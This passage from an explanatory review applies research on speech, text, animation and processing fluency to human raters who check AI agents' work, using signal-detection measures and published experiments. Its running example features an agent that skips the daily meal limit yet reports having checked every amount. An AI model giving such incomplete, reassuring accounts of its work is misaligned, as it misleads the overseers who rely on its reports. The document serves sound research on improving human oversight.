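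Arima and colleagues suspected that these results differ because readers differ. They gave 77 American students, all native English speakers, eight passages of 206 to 291 words each. For four of the passages, a synthetic voice read aloud at 200 words a minute while the student followed the text. The student read the other four silently. After each passage, the student answered two true-or-false questions about its wording and two that required understanding. The researchers also divided the students into two groups by vocabulary size.

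On average, the voice made no difference. But on easy passages, it lowered the comprehension scores of students with large vocabularies and raised those of students with smaller ones. It had no significant effect on harder passages or on questions about wording. The researchers say the scores fell because skilled readers didn't need the voice but still had to use working memory to process it.

Pacing may be a simpler explanation. With narration, the screen moved on when the voice finished, while silent readers clicked when they were ready. The voice may have slowed good readers too much or stopped weaker ones from skimming. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities from a load on working memory.

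In their second experiment, Arima and colleagues gave the same passages to 45 multilingual students in Malaysia whose first language was not English. Narration had no significant overall effect. A follow-up analysis found that students with larger vocabularies understood harder passages better with narration, but this is weak evidence because the overall test had not shown that the effect of narration varied between groups. The experiment also had fewer participants than the minimum of 72 the researchers had calculated they needed.

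The evidence is firmer that text helps people listening in a second language. *Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022) covers 29 reviews of 1,189 studies and 78,177 people. Captions on second-language videos were among the changes with the largest benefits. Captions repeat what the speaker is saying, but they aren't redundant for a listener who misses a foreign word and can find it in the text.

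Speech can be redundant even when it does not repeat written text word for word. In *When Auditory Presentations Should and Should not be a Component of Multimedia Instruction*, Leahy, Chandler and Sweller (2003) found that a spoken explanation helped when pupils could not understand the graphic without it. In their second experiment, the explanation was not essential and resembled text already in the graphic, and it hindered learning.

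### People who already know the subject

Whether people need an explanation depends on how much they already know. In experiments published in 2000, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller taught trainees to use a technical diagram and followed them as they gained knowledge. At first the trainees learned most from the diagram with a spoken explanation. After more training the spoken version lost its advantage, and after further training the same people did better with the diagram alone.

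Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1998) found a similar change with written text. Beginners learned more about electrical circuits from a diagram with the explanation inside it than from the diagram alone. More experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone. Moving text closer to a picture therefore helps only people who need the text.

Cognitive load theorists call this the expertise reversal effect. A beginner has no schema for the circuit, so the explanation supplies the connections between its parts. An experienced person already has the schema and must compare it with the explanation, which uses working memory but teaches nothing new. Speech can make the problem worse because listeners can't skip familiar material as easily as readers can.

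The pattern has appeared in many subjects and with several kinds of help, including worked examples, but its cause is less certain. Much of the evidence that the extra help raises load comes from people's own ratings, and some researchers think the cause is motivation, for example because experienced learners get bored with explanations they don't need. It is also easy to use expertise to explain a result after the fact. Leahy and Sweller suggest that long speech did less damage in their second contour-map experiment because those pupils were half a year further on and attended a stronger school. This is plausible, but they had not predicted it.

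### Unpublished results and the reply from defenders

The modality effect may look stronger than it is because of publication bias. Experiments that find no difference are harder to publish, which can inflate the average published effect. Suppose speech has a true advantage of 0.2 standard deviations, and researchers test it with 20 students in each group. The measured difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If journals print only significant results, every published advantage for speech will be at least three times the true one. Combining those papers in a meta-analysis will narrow the margin of error but won't remove this bias.

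Reinwein tried to correct for this in the 2012 reanalysis that put the advantage at 0.20 instead of Ginns's 0.72. The correction may not account for the whole drop, because Reinwein also averaged twice as many effects. Any such correction also has to infer the missing results from the published ones, for instance from a shortage of small experiments with weak effects. The estimate of 0.20 therefore rests on assumptions, but it makes it hard to accept 0.72 as the advantage to expect in general.

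FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry on *Cognitive principles of multimedia learning*, lists one attempt to replicate Moreno and Mayer's 1999 paper, one of the founding studies, by Lindow and colleagues (2011). They found no modality effect when they presented text and pictures in sequence. The original effect in that condition had seemed to show that speech has a benefit beyond leaving the eyes free to look at the pictures.

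Supporters of the effect still cite much larger averages. *When more isn't better*, a 2025 paper on multimedia design, cites a review that found an advantage of about 0.74 for spoken words across dozens of experiments. Supporters mainly reply to the failures by arguing that the effect has limits, and that an average over all kinds of lessons understates a strong benefit under the right conditions. Wang and colleagues interpret their own results this way. They found that the advantage rose to 0.50 on retention and 0.59 on transfer when the pictures moved, and that it was also larger than average in short lessons.

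Leahy and Sweller argue that transience explains the failed experiments better than pacing does, and that researchers who found no benefit had probably used speech that was too long or complex. They acknowledge that they did not vary who controlled the pace. Tabbers's lesson also fits this argument poorly, because its listeners heard at most four sentences at a time and could replay them, yet learned less than the readers.

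The reply explains well why results vary, but it doesn't rule out publication bias, because missing experiments could inflate the averages for fixed-pace lessons and moving pictures as well as the overall average. Tabbers and van der Spoel's two failed replications used the original lightning animation, a short lesson with moving pictures that should have favoured speech. They don't settle the matter, because two experiments of that size would both miss a true advantage of 0.5 about a quarter of the time.

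### Moving pictures and still ones

Animation has the same weakness as speech, because each frame replaces the one before. A viewer comparing the start of a process with its end must remember the start. A row of still pictures keeps every stage in view, but the viewer has to work out what happened between one picture and the next.

On average, people learn somewhat more from animations than from still pictures. Höffler and Leutner (2007) combined 26 studies and found an advantage of 0.37 standard deviations. Berney and Bétrancourt (2016) combined 61 studies with about 7,000 people and found an advantage of 0.23. At 0.23, the average person who saw an animation would outscore about 59% of those who saw still pictures.

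Berney and Bétrancourt found that animation had a significant advantage over still pictures when learners could not control the pace. Transience would suggest the reverse, that animation does best when people can pause it. Animation also had a significant advantage when a spoken commentary accompanied it, which fits the idea that people can't read and watch at once. These are comparisons between different studies, so other differences in the lessons may explain the results.

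#### Human movement

The advantage is much larger when people learn a physical skill. Höffler and Leutner put it at 1.06 for procedural-motor knowledge, which is knowing how to carry out a movement. In later experiments on hand movements, Anna Wong and colleagues (2009) taught children to fold paper, and Paul Ayres and colleagues (2009) taught students to tie knots and take apart puzzle rings. The children and the students both learned better from moving pictures than from a series of stills.

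Cognitive load theorists call this the human movement effect. Tamara van Gog and colleagues (2009) proposed that people can follow human movement with little load on working memory because they are so used to learning by watching others, and that this would make up for the movement's transience. They connected this ability with mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. The paper-folding and knot-tying experiments measured learning, so they don't test the link to mirror neurons.

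A simpler explanation is that the video showed exactly what the learner later had to do. A still picture of a half-tied knot leaves out the path of the rope, which is most of the skill. Neither explanation clearly applies to a recording of an AI agent at work, which shows a moving cursor and opening windows but no hands.

#### Dividing a video into segments

Pauses are a simple way to reduce the harm from transience. Mayer and Chandler (2001) divided the lightning animation into short segments and let students press a button to start each one. These students did better on transfer questions than students who watched the animation without pauses. A pause gives people time to connect what they have just seen before more arrives. Pauses may also help by showing where one step ends and the next begins.

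Noetel and colleagues count segmenting among the changes with robust support, along with animation and spoken words. The contour-map experiments suggest that segmenting matters most for information that disappears, such as speech. When Leahy and Sweller divided the long passages, scores rose by about three points for pupils who listened and by less than half a point for pupils who read. But listeners don't always gain from being able to pause. In the 2001 experiment by Tabbers and colleagues, listeners scored 63% on transfer whether or not they controlled the pace. That lesson was already in short fragments, so there may have been little left to gain.

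Segmenting is also subject to expertise reversal. Spanjers and colleagues (2011) showed students animated worked examples with or without breaks. Beginners performed equally well in both conditions but needed less effort with breaks, while students who knew more about the subject did not benefit from them.

### Which format tends to win

The table describes learning, measured by tests after a lesson. "Moderate" means that several experiments or a meta-analysis support the result, but its size is uncertain because of publication bias, failed replications or differences between studies.

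| Condition | Format that tends to win | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pace, with pictures that move | Spoken words | Moderate; pooled advantages of 0.4 to 0.6, possibly inflated |
| Learner controls the pace | Written words, or no difference | Moderate that speech loses its advantage; weaker that text wins |
| Long or complex passages | Written words | Limited; a few small experiments, mostly by the same two researchers |
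| Very short passages at a fixed pace | Spoken words | Limited, for the same reason |
| Speech without pictures, with identical text as an option | Speech and text together | Moderate; a meta-analysis of 57 studies |
| Narrated graphic, with identical text as an option | Speech without the text | Moderate; second-language listeners are an exception |
| Written text, with identical speech as an option | Depends on the reader | Weak; results conflict |
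| Learner already knows the subject | Graphic with little or no explanation | Moderate; the pattern is firmer than the explanation |
| A process that changes over time | Animation, by a small margin | Fairly strong; two meta-analyses agree on the direction |
| A skill done with the hands | Video or animation | Fairly strong for learning to perform the skill |
| Long video or animation | Short segments with pauses | Fairly strong for beginners; weak for experienced learners |

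## What the theory predicts for a rater, and where checking differs from learning

To apply these findings to raters, we have to replace "learns more" with an outcome that matters in checking. The obvious replacement is a higher d′ (the rater is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones) or the same d′ in less time.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted from documents. Both the information they received beforehand and the design of the display affected how well they detected errors.

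### Six predictions

The findings on students lead to six predictions, and experiments with raters could contradict any of them.

1. Evidence placed beside the claim it supports raises d′ or saves time. The gain should be largest where several items interact, as with the two meals, and close to zero for a taxi fare. An equal gain on both would suggest that the layout is just more convenient. If raters finish sooner but their d′ falls, they have only traded accuracy for speed.

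2. Speech helps when the rater must watch something that moves and cannot pause it. The benefit should disappear when the rater has a pause button or the picture is still. If a voice helped in those cases too, that would revive the idea that speech adds working memory capacity.

3. Written words win when the material is long, complex or open to rereading. A rater often needs an exact figure or phrase a second time. The prediction fails if raters who hear a long explanation check as well and as quickly as raters who read it.

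4. Speech that repeats visible text gives no gain, except perhaps to weaker readers. This is the hardest of the six to confirm, because a small experiment will often find no difference even when there is one.

5. Experts gain less from explanation than novices. There is an argument for the opposite result, though. An expert can notice that an explanation is bad, while a novice may have no grounds for doubting it.

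6. Showing actions helps only if the rater can pause, search and compare. This goes furthest beyond the evidence on students, who learned slightly more from animations than from still pictures even when they couldn't control the pace. But a teacher designs an animation to show what matters, while a recording of an agent may contain a hundred routine steps and one revealing moment. The word "only" makes the prediction easy to refute. One sound experiment in which uninterrupted playback raised d′ would be enough.

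### The expense claim under four displays

The meal check shows how these predictions work together. Suppose the recording of the agent lasts two minutes and the rater cannot pause it. The agent opens the dinner receipt, enters €44.00, opens the lunch receipt, enters €18.50 and submits the form for approval. It never opens the page with the daily limit. It explains, in writing or in speech, that it removed €12.00 for wine and compared every amount with its receipt. The rater has the form and the receipts throughout.

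| Display | What the rater has to hold in mind | What the rater could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written note alone | To check the deduction: the dinner total, the price of the wine and the amount entered. To check the limit: the two meal amounts, their shared date and the €60 | That the agent never looked up the limit |
| Silent recording alone | The €44.00 and its date until the lunch receipt appears, a guess at why €56.00 became €44.00, and the pages opened so far | The reason for the deduction |
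| Recording with written reasons beside it | The amount, the date and the pages opened so far, plus the sentence just read while looking back at the picture | Whatever happens on the screen during reading |
| Recording with spoken reasons | The amount, the date and the pages opened so far, plus the last spoken sentence until the matching action appears | An amount spoken only once, and anything the commentary leaves out |

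With the note, the rater can finish checking the deduction before starting on the limit, and so holds at most four items in mind at once. The recordings demand more because the rater has to remember things that have left the screen. Of the two recordings with words, the theory favours the spoken version. But only the recordings contain evidence that the agent never opened the page with the limit. Someone would need them to judge whether the agent works reliably, but not to check whether the claim is payable.

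None of the four displays puts the day's total next to the limit. A line on the form showing "€62.50 of €60.00" for 14 May would reduce the check to comparing two numbers, and would probably help more than switching from text to speech. But to add it, the designer would have to know in advance that agents tend to get daily totals wrong.

The table also leaves out the step of thinking of the daily limit at all, which may be the hardest part. A student receives the question along with the material, so a theorist can count the elements needed to answer it, but a rater has to come up with the question. A rater who never thinks of the limit has fewer elements in mind than one who does, and would truthfully report less effort.

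### Judging material instead of learning it

The students in these experiments could do well by believing every word, because the material was true. A rater who does this approves every output, including the wrong ones. A format that makes words easier to absorb therefore helps a rater only if the words are right or the rater uses the time saved to test them.

Raters also often have something to check against. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of work, without any AI, in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*. They deliberately introduced errors while entering 20 data sheets, then asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct the errors. Some students compared the entries with the sheets by eye, some read the data aloud alone, some read it aloud with a partner, and some entered everything a second time and resolved the mismatches (double entry).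 Double entry was substantially more accurate than the other methods.

Reading aloud alone was often substantially more accurate than reading with a partner. But Ibarra, Willick and colleagues (2016) timed the same four methods with 154 undergraduates and, in *Partner read aloud*, called the partner method "data checking at its fastest". It may be faster because the checker can listen to the partner while looking at the entries.

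The students who used double entry still made some errors. Each time, they had made their two sets of entries match each other but not the original sheet, and sometimes they introduced new errors in the process. A rater with an explanation could do something similar. The agent's note and the form agree that the dinner comes to €44.00 after the wine. This agreement can seem like confirmation, but both came from the agent, and only the receipts and the company's rules are independent of it.

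Errors are rare in the outputs a rater checks, and nothing in a lesson corresponds to this. A rater who has approved sixty sound claims in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and no layout removes that expectation. An experimenter who makes half the outputs wrong to collect enough data unintentionally removes the expectation.

An explanation may also persuade. A textbook author usually knows the subject, but an agent that overlooked the daily limit will also leave it out of its explanation. *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent output changes when people stop checking, because they stop once an answer sounds right, before testing it against the constraints of the task. It also distinguishes reading a rationale from being able to reconstruct it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that putting a human in the loop is a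 solution only if that person can independently see what is happening in it.

Both papers argue from earlier research and report no new experiment on this point. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) have data on it from an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, but they did not simply defer to it. Overall, they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

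### How lower load can raise acceptance and leave d′ unchanged

Cognitive load theory predicts that a better layout will raise d′. The layout frees working memory, which a rater may use to compare more figures. Wrong outputs then seem more wrong to the rater, while correct ones don't.

But an easier screen can also make every output seem a little less wrong, whether or not it is correct, because people tend to treat ease as a sign of truth. If impressions of correct and incorrect outputs shift equally, the distance between them, d′, stays the same. The rater's threshold for rejecting an output also stays the same, so fewer outputs reach it. Because *c* measures that threshold from the midpoint between the two sets of impressions, *c* rises.

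Suppose a rater, Carla, checks 200 claims on an old screen and 200 similar claims on a new one, which has a fluent summary above the form. Half the claims in each set are wrong.

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims rejected | 77 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct claims rejected | 23 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Claims accepted | 100 of 200 | 129 of 200 |
| d′ | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| *c* | 0.00 | +0.49 |

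With the new screen, Carla is no better at telling wrong claims from correct ones, but she accepts 29 more claims, 17 of them wrong. Her manager might not notice, because if only 100 of 2,000 claims are wrong and her rates stay the same, the new screen raises her accuracy from 77% to 88%. She probably also works faster and reports less effort.

Over those 2,000 claims, Carla approves 17 more wrong ones with the new screen but returns 228 fewer correct ones. The new screen is therefore worse only if approving a wrong claim does more than about 13 times as much harm as returning a correct one. That seems unlikely when a claim is €2.50 over the limit, but it could easily be true when the decision is whether to let an agent delete a customer database.

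Ease could also raise both d′ and acceptance. If the new screen increased Carla's d′ to 1.8 and her *c* to 0.5, she would reject about 66 of the 100 wrong claims and 8 of the correct ones. She would tell wrong claims from correct ones better than she did with the old screen, but would catch fewer errors.

#### Evidence on ease and belief

People do seem to accept statements more readily when they are easy to process. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz printed true and false statements in black or yellow ink on white. People judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance, and the easily read black ones more often than chance, whether or not they were true.

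Repetition has a similar effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After a correction for the inflated results of small studies, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. If an agent ends every note with the same statement that it checked the receipts, raters might therefore become more likely to believe it. But they have some protection, because the effect tends to be smaller when people judge a statement's truth the first time they see it.

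The effect also seems to depend on contrast. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, it occurs reliably only when people see easy and difficult statements together. In *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, a related photo made a trivia claim seem truer to people who also saw claims without photos, but not when each person saw only one type of display. Making every output equally easy to read may therefore do little to raise acceptance. The risk is greater when only some outputs come with a polished explanation.

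Ease can also be a fair guide to truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims* points out that a coherent and valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. If an agent's explanations became muddled whenever its work was wrong, raters who relied on ease would catch more errors. Lin and colleagues doubt that AI output helps in this way, because it tends to be fluent and plausible whether or not it is factual.

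Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, found that easier reading improved judgement in a task close to checking an AI's reasoning. They gave 76 psychology students 64 short arguments each and asked whether the conclusions followed. Half the students read the arguments in clear black type and half in a small, light grey script. Sensitivity, on a measure similar to d′, was 0.92 with the clear type and 0.51 with the script, while the two groups were about equally inclined to call an argument valid. Load theory would predict this result, but each student saw only one kind of type, so none experienced the contrast between easy and hard type that seems to produce the effect on acceptance.

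Trippas and colleagues had expected the hard-to-read type to help by making students think more carefully, as it had in an earlier experiment that others struggled to replicate. They also cite evidence that material that is hard to see can be easier to recognise later. If both results hold, the same change could help a student remember material but make a rater's judgement worse.

The idea that difficulty makes people more careful has some support elsewhere. Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked people how many animals Moses took on the ark. When the question was hard to read, people were more likely to notice that it should have said Noah.

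Fort and Shulman's own results suggest that ease helps people detect misinformation. They had 1,019 people do an easy or a difficult task before judging true and false information. People who found the task easier felt more confident that they understood current events, and those who felt more confident were better at detecting misinformation. But the ease came from the earlier task, so the experiment doesn't show whether people catch errors better in text that is itself easy to read. The link between confidence and detection is also only a correlation, and may exist because better-informed people were both more confident and better at detecting misinformation.

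### Attempts to extend the theory to AI

*Overloaded minds and machines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the limits of human working memory with those of AI systems. An AI system can fail when a task exceeds its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. One of the four researchers is Fred Paas, a cognitive load theorist who introduced the nine-point effort scale. The researchers argue that people and AI systems both work in a limited space and cope by grouping information into chunks. One difference they identify is metacognition, the human ability to monitor one's own thinking.

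Wang, Liu, Zou and Paas build on this to develop a model they call "bounded agent complementarity", in which people and AI systems divide the load between them as conditions change. Their paper is a review. They argue from existing research and offer predictions for others to test, so the paper is not evidence about how well raters check.

The model also has a problem when the person's job is to check the AI. A rater overloaded by the expense claim could ask the agent whether any limits apply. That would reduce the load, but the answer would come from the system that overlooked the limit. The rater also has to notice that they are overloaded, which is harder when the text is easy to read.

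*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the concept of cognitive load to AI models. It introduces ToolLoad-Bench, a set of tasks for models that use software tools, with a load that researchers can adjust. Each model's performance dropped sharply as the load increased. Such tests might help predict which of an agent's runs are most likely to contain errors, but because they involve no people, they can't show whether a rater would notice those errors.

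Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, address the choice between spoken and written explanations directly. They treat an explanation as a message that tells a user how much each feature of a case contributed to a model's prediction. Their main measures are:

comprehension efficiency = share of information retained ÷ cognitive load

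cognitive load = α × duration + β × complexity

trust calibration error = average of |*T* − *Q*|

Here *T* is the user's trust and *Q* is the probability that the model is correct. Rajhans and Khawarey generated 360 artificial samples based on finance and genetics tasks and had no human participants. In these samples, text had higher comprehension efficiency and voice had lower calibration error.

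These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about voice and text. For example, they allow duration to mean either seconds of audio or number of words. A 60-word explanation spoken at 200 words a minute would have a duration of 18 in seconds but 60 in words, so the α chosen for each format could determine which has the greater load. Finding the right values would require measurements of people, which Rajhans and Khawarey leave to future work.

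The result on trust is also hard to reconcile with their expectations. They suggest that a voice raises trust without making the model more accurate, which they call a modest over-trust effect, yet they report that voice improves calibration. More trust improves calibration only when people trust the model too little. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. If readers trust it at 55% and listeners at 65%, voice reduces the gap between trust and accuracy from 15 points to 5. If readers trust it at 75% and listeners at 85%, voice increases the gap from 5 points to 15.

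Perfect calibration in this sense would not make someone a good rater. A person who gives each of this model's outputs a 70% chance of being correct matches its overall accuracy exactly, but may be unable to tell its wrong outputs from its correct ones (a d′ of 0).

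## Experiments comparing speech with text when people monitor or check

Rajhans and Khawarey left measurements of people to future work, but an earlier experiment had compared voice and text in a checking task. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (2021), González, Bansal and colleagues paid 525 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to accept or reject an AI's answers to factual questions. Each person judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. They earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for rejecting one.

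The AI took its answers from Wikipedia. One group got only the answer, and another also got the AI's confidence as a percentage. The other groups got the answer, the confidence and one kind of evidence: the Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer, the whole passage around it, or a new sentence the researchers wrote to include more of the passage's content. Spoken responses lasted about 15 seconds with one sentence of evidence and 30 to 40 seconds with a passage. The table shows how often people made the right decision.

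| What people got with the answer | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a rewritten, denser sentence | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Confidence and a passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

When the evidence was one sentence, listeners and readers performed almost equally well. When it was a passage, readers made about seven more correct decisions per hundred than listeners, a statistically significant difference. Listeners did significantly worse with a passage than with a single sentence. Readers did slightly better, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

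Half the answers were wrong, so we can calculate the detection and false-alarm rates from the paper's figures. The d′ values below are approximate because they come from group averages.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only, heard | 60% | 24% | 0.97 |
| One sentence, heard | 66% | 15% | 1.46 |
| One sentence, read | 68% | 19% | 1.36 |
| Passage, read | 70% | 15% | 1.57 |

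With the evidence, people in these three groups rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. The spoken passage was less useful. People who heard it accepted more correct answers than people who heard only the confidence, but not significantly fewer wrong ones.

This is good evidence for the third prediction, that written words work better when the material is long, but the reason is less clear. Listeners may have forgotten the beginning of a passage before they reached the end, as the transient information effect would suggest. They may also have stopped paying attention, since the 40 spoken passages took 20 to 27 minutes to hear. Only 30% of listeners thought the responses were the right length, compared with over 85% of people who read the same passages. Duration can't be the whole explanation, because the denser sentence took no longer to hear than the original but led to worse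 decisions. Nobody read the denser sentence, so we can't tell from this experiment whether density is harder for listeners than for readers.

The evidence was also more dependable than a rater could expect in practice, because González and colleagues removed questions that the AI had answered correctly but with evidence that didn't support the answer. Anyone who rejected every unsupported answer would therefore never have rejected a correct one. A rater with the same habit would reject good work when an agent did the right thing but explained it badly.

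Even so, people often accepted wrong answers, and often to the same 30% of the questions. In most of these cases, the evidence made the answer plausible but didn't confirm it. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the AI named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence saying that he was a Portuguese priest and friar. The sentence has nothing to do with adoption, and the right answer was Saint William of Perth. In about a third of the cases, words in the evidence matched words in the question. The AI answered that baseball's National League has 30 teams, and its evidence contained the number 30, but as the total for two leagues of 15. A listener who misses what the 30 refers to can't go back and check, as a reader can.

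A replay button may only partly solve this. González and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Randall Lund in which some second-language learners gained less from hearing a passage again than from rereading it, though these learners may find listening harder than most raters would. In Clinton-Lisell's broader meta-analysis, the advantage of reading was largest on questions that required inferences. Deciding whether a passage supports an answer requires this kind of inference.

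Listening can still speed up a comparison between two sources. In the data-checking experiments, having a partner read the figures aloud was the fastest method but not the most accurate. A voice reading out the receipts for the expense claim might therefore help a rater check the taxi fares faster, at some risk of missing a wrong amount.

### Agreement with a spoken AI

Speech did best in an experiment on judging claims from the internet. In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) asked 375 people to rate the credibility of four statements each, on a scale from 1 to 100. A rating counted as accurate if it fell in the right quarter of the scale. One group worked without help. The others got an AI's verdict, the number of web articles for and against the statement, and the average credibility of those sources, all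 presented as text, speech, charts, or charts combined with text or speech.

| | Ratings in the right quarter |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

The AI's verdict was always right, so anyone who copied it would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measured how much people went along with a correct AI. Speech raised accuracy here, but if it makes people agree more whether or not the AI is right, it would also increase overreliance on a system that makes mistakes. Robbemond and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test wrong verdicts.

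The advantage of speech over text is also uncertain. Without charts, speech led text by 8.4 points, which falls just short of statistical significance even if each person's four ratings count as independent. With charts, the lead was smaller, at 5.7 points, which does not fit the classroom pattern, in which a voice helps because there is a picture to look at. Ratings of trust in the system did not differ significantly between the formats.

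For blind users, a spoken answer may be the only practical format. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, a 2026 paper on a map that people explore by touch and sound, summarises earlier research on how they check such answers. In one study, blind and low-vision people who believed an image recogniser was right were almost as certain when it was wrong as when it was correct. The paper also says that people check by testing the system on something they already know, asking a sighted person or trying a second device, but by then the spoken answer has gone. Sighted raters who listen to an agent's account can check it more easily by looking at the work itself.

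*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) reports an online experiment on a different kind of error. The study began with 152 participants, who judged whether voices were human or synthetic. They were most accurate with authentic speech and least accurate with synthetic speech, and cues meant to affect their trust made no reliable difference on their own. These results are little evidence of how well people check content, because a rater can know that a voice is synthetic and still believe a false statement it reads out.

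### A cooking game with a talking agent

Testing the second prediction, that speech helps when the rater must watch something moving that they cannot pause, requires a different kind of task. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) compared speech and text in Overcooked, a video game in which two players make and serve soup in a shared kitchen. Each of the 38 participants played four 80-second rounds with an AI agent. A counter in the middle of the kitchen made it easy for the two players to get in each other's way.

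One part of the agent chose a small goal, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and another part chose the moves. The messages came directly from the choice of goal. In a pilot, players found a constant stream of messages overwhelming, so the final version announced a goal only at certain moments, such as when the human was blocking the agent's path or the agent changed its goal. It waited at least six seconds between messages.

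Fourteen players saw each message for four seconds in a dark bar at the bottom of the screen. Ten heard the same words in a synthetic voice, and fourteen received no messages.

| | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per round | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | – | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | – | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

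Players without messages scored highest, but neither kind of message changed the score significantly. Players who heard the messages improved fastest, though this difference was not significant either. Together, the average scores and rates of improvement imply that listeners started about 19 points behind the players without messages and caught up by the last round. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages helped people adapt to the agent, but it is just as possible that the voice distracted players at first and that they got used to it.

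Players given text and players given speech reported almost the same workload. But several players in the text group did not notice the messages until later rounds, including one who had been watching the middle of the screen and noticed them only in the last round. For these players, the experiment was partly comparing speech with no messages, and their low workload ratings do not show that the text was easy to process.

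#### What groups of 14 and 10 can reveal

Fernandes and Sardinha calculate that their comparison of speech and text had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was 1.12 standard deviations or more. A difference of 1.12 would mean that the average listener outscored about 87% of readers. With groups of the size they used, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about 0.4 standard deviations.

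They measured a difference of 0.14, with a margin of error from roughly −0.7 to +1.0, so the result is compatible with a large benefit from speech, no benefit or considerable harm. In lessons with a fixed pace, the pooled advantage of speech was about 0.44. An experiment with groups of 14 and 10 would miss an advantage of that size more than four times in five. Detecting it reliably would take about 80 people in each group.

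A larger experiment of the same kind would still not measure how well people check. Players cooperated with the agent and were scored on their joint output, so a player who noticed every mistake but could do nothing about it would have scored no better than one who noticed none. Nobody asked players whether an action was correct, so no detection rate or d′ can be calculated.

#### The weaker bond with the speaking agent

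The only clear difference was that players who heard the agent speak rated their bond with it lower than players who read its messages or received none. This difference remained significant after a correction for the 13 scales tested, although small experiments that find a significant effect are likely to exaggerate its size.

Fernandes and Sardinha think the voice raised expectations that the agent could not meet. Someone who says "I'm going to get an onion" seems to be committing to it. But this agent chose its goal again at every step of the game, so it could announce one thing and immediately do another. Speech made the mismatch hard to miss. Other explanations are possible. The voice came from each player's web browser and may sometimes have sounded unpleasant, and text players would not have resented messages they hadn't seen.

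Noticing such a mismatch would help a rater. One player in the text group noticed that the agent announced one action and then took another, and began to watch what it did instead of relying on what it said. If speech makes people more likely to do this, it could improve checking even as it makes the agent less likeable. The experiment didn't count how many players in each group noticed a mismatch. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups, but they came from a two-question scale with poor reliability.

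### Expertise in the Minecraft study

Most of the Overcooked players were experienced gamers, with an average self-rating of 8.1 out of 10 for familiarity with video games. An earlier study suggests that this experience matters. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with an AI teammate in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. In both experiments, each person received no explanation in one condition, a short phrase giving the AI's current decision in another, and a decision tree (a diagram of the conditions that led to each of the AI's actions) in the third. All the explanations appeared on the screen.

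In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each condition. Every two minutes the picture disappeared and they answered questions about what was going on. Explanations did not improve their answers about the current situation, probably because all three conditions included a live view of what the AI was doing. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand how the AI made decisions, but only the decision tree helped them predict what it would do next.

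In the second experiment, 30 people had to build a house with the AI as quickly as possible. The researchers had divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts based on how long each took to build the house alone. The novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the decision tree. The experts took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the screen showed both the AI's action and its estimate of the player's action than when it showed only the AI's action.

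Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful teammate would do, so reading about it took more attention than it was worth. This fits the expertise reversal effect, but the evidence is weak. The groups were small, and the researchers assigned participants to them only after seeing their solo building times. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

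The decision tree had helped viewers predict the AI's behaviour, but it did not help novices build faster. The viewers only had to understand the AI, whereas the builders had to read the tree while building. A rater who can pause a recording to read is more like the viewers, and one who must approve actions while doing other work is more like the builders. How players rate an AI would be a poor guide to which explanation to give either rater, since players rated the AI with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one without explanations, whether or not the tree made them faster.

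### Messages to people who are watching a display

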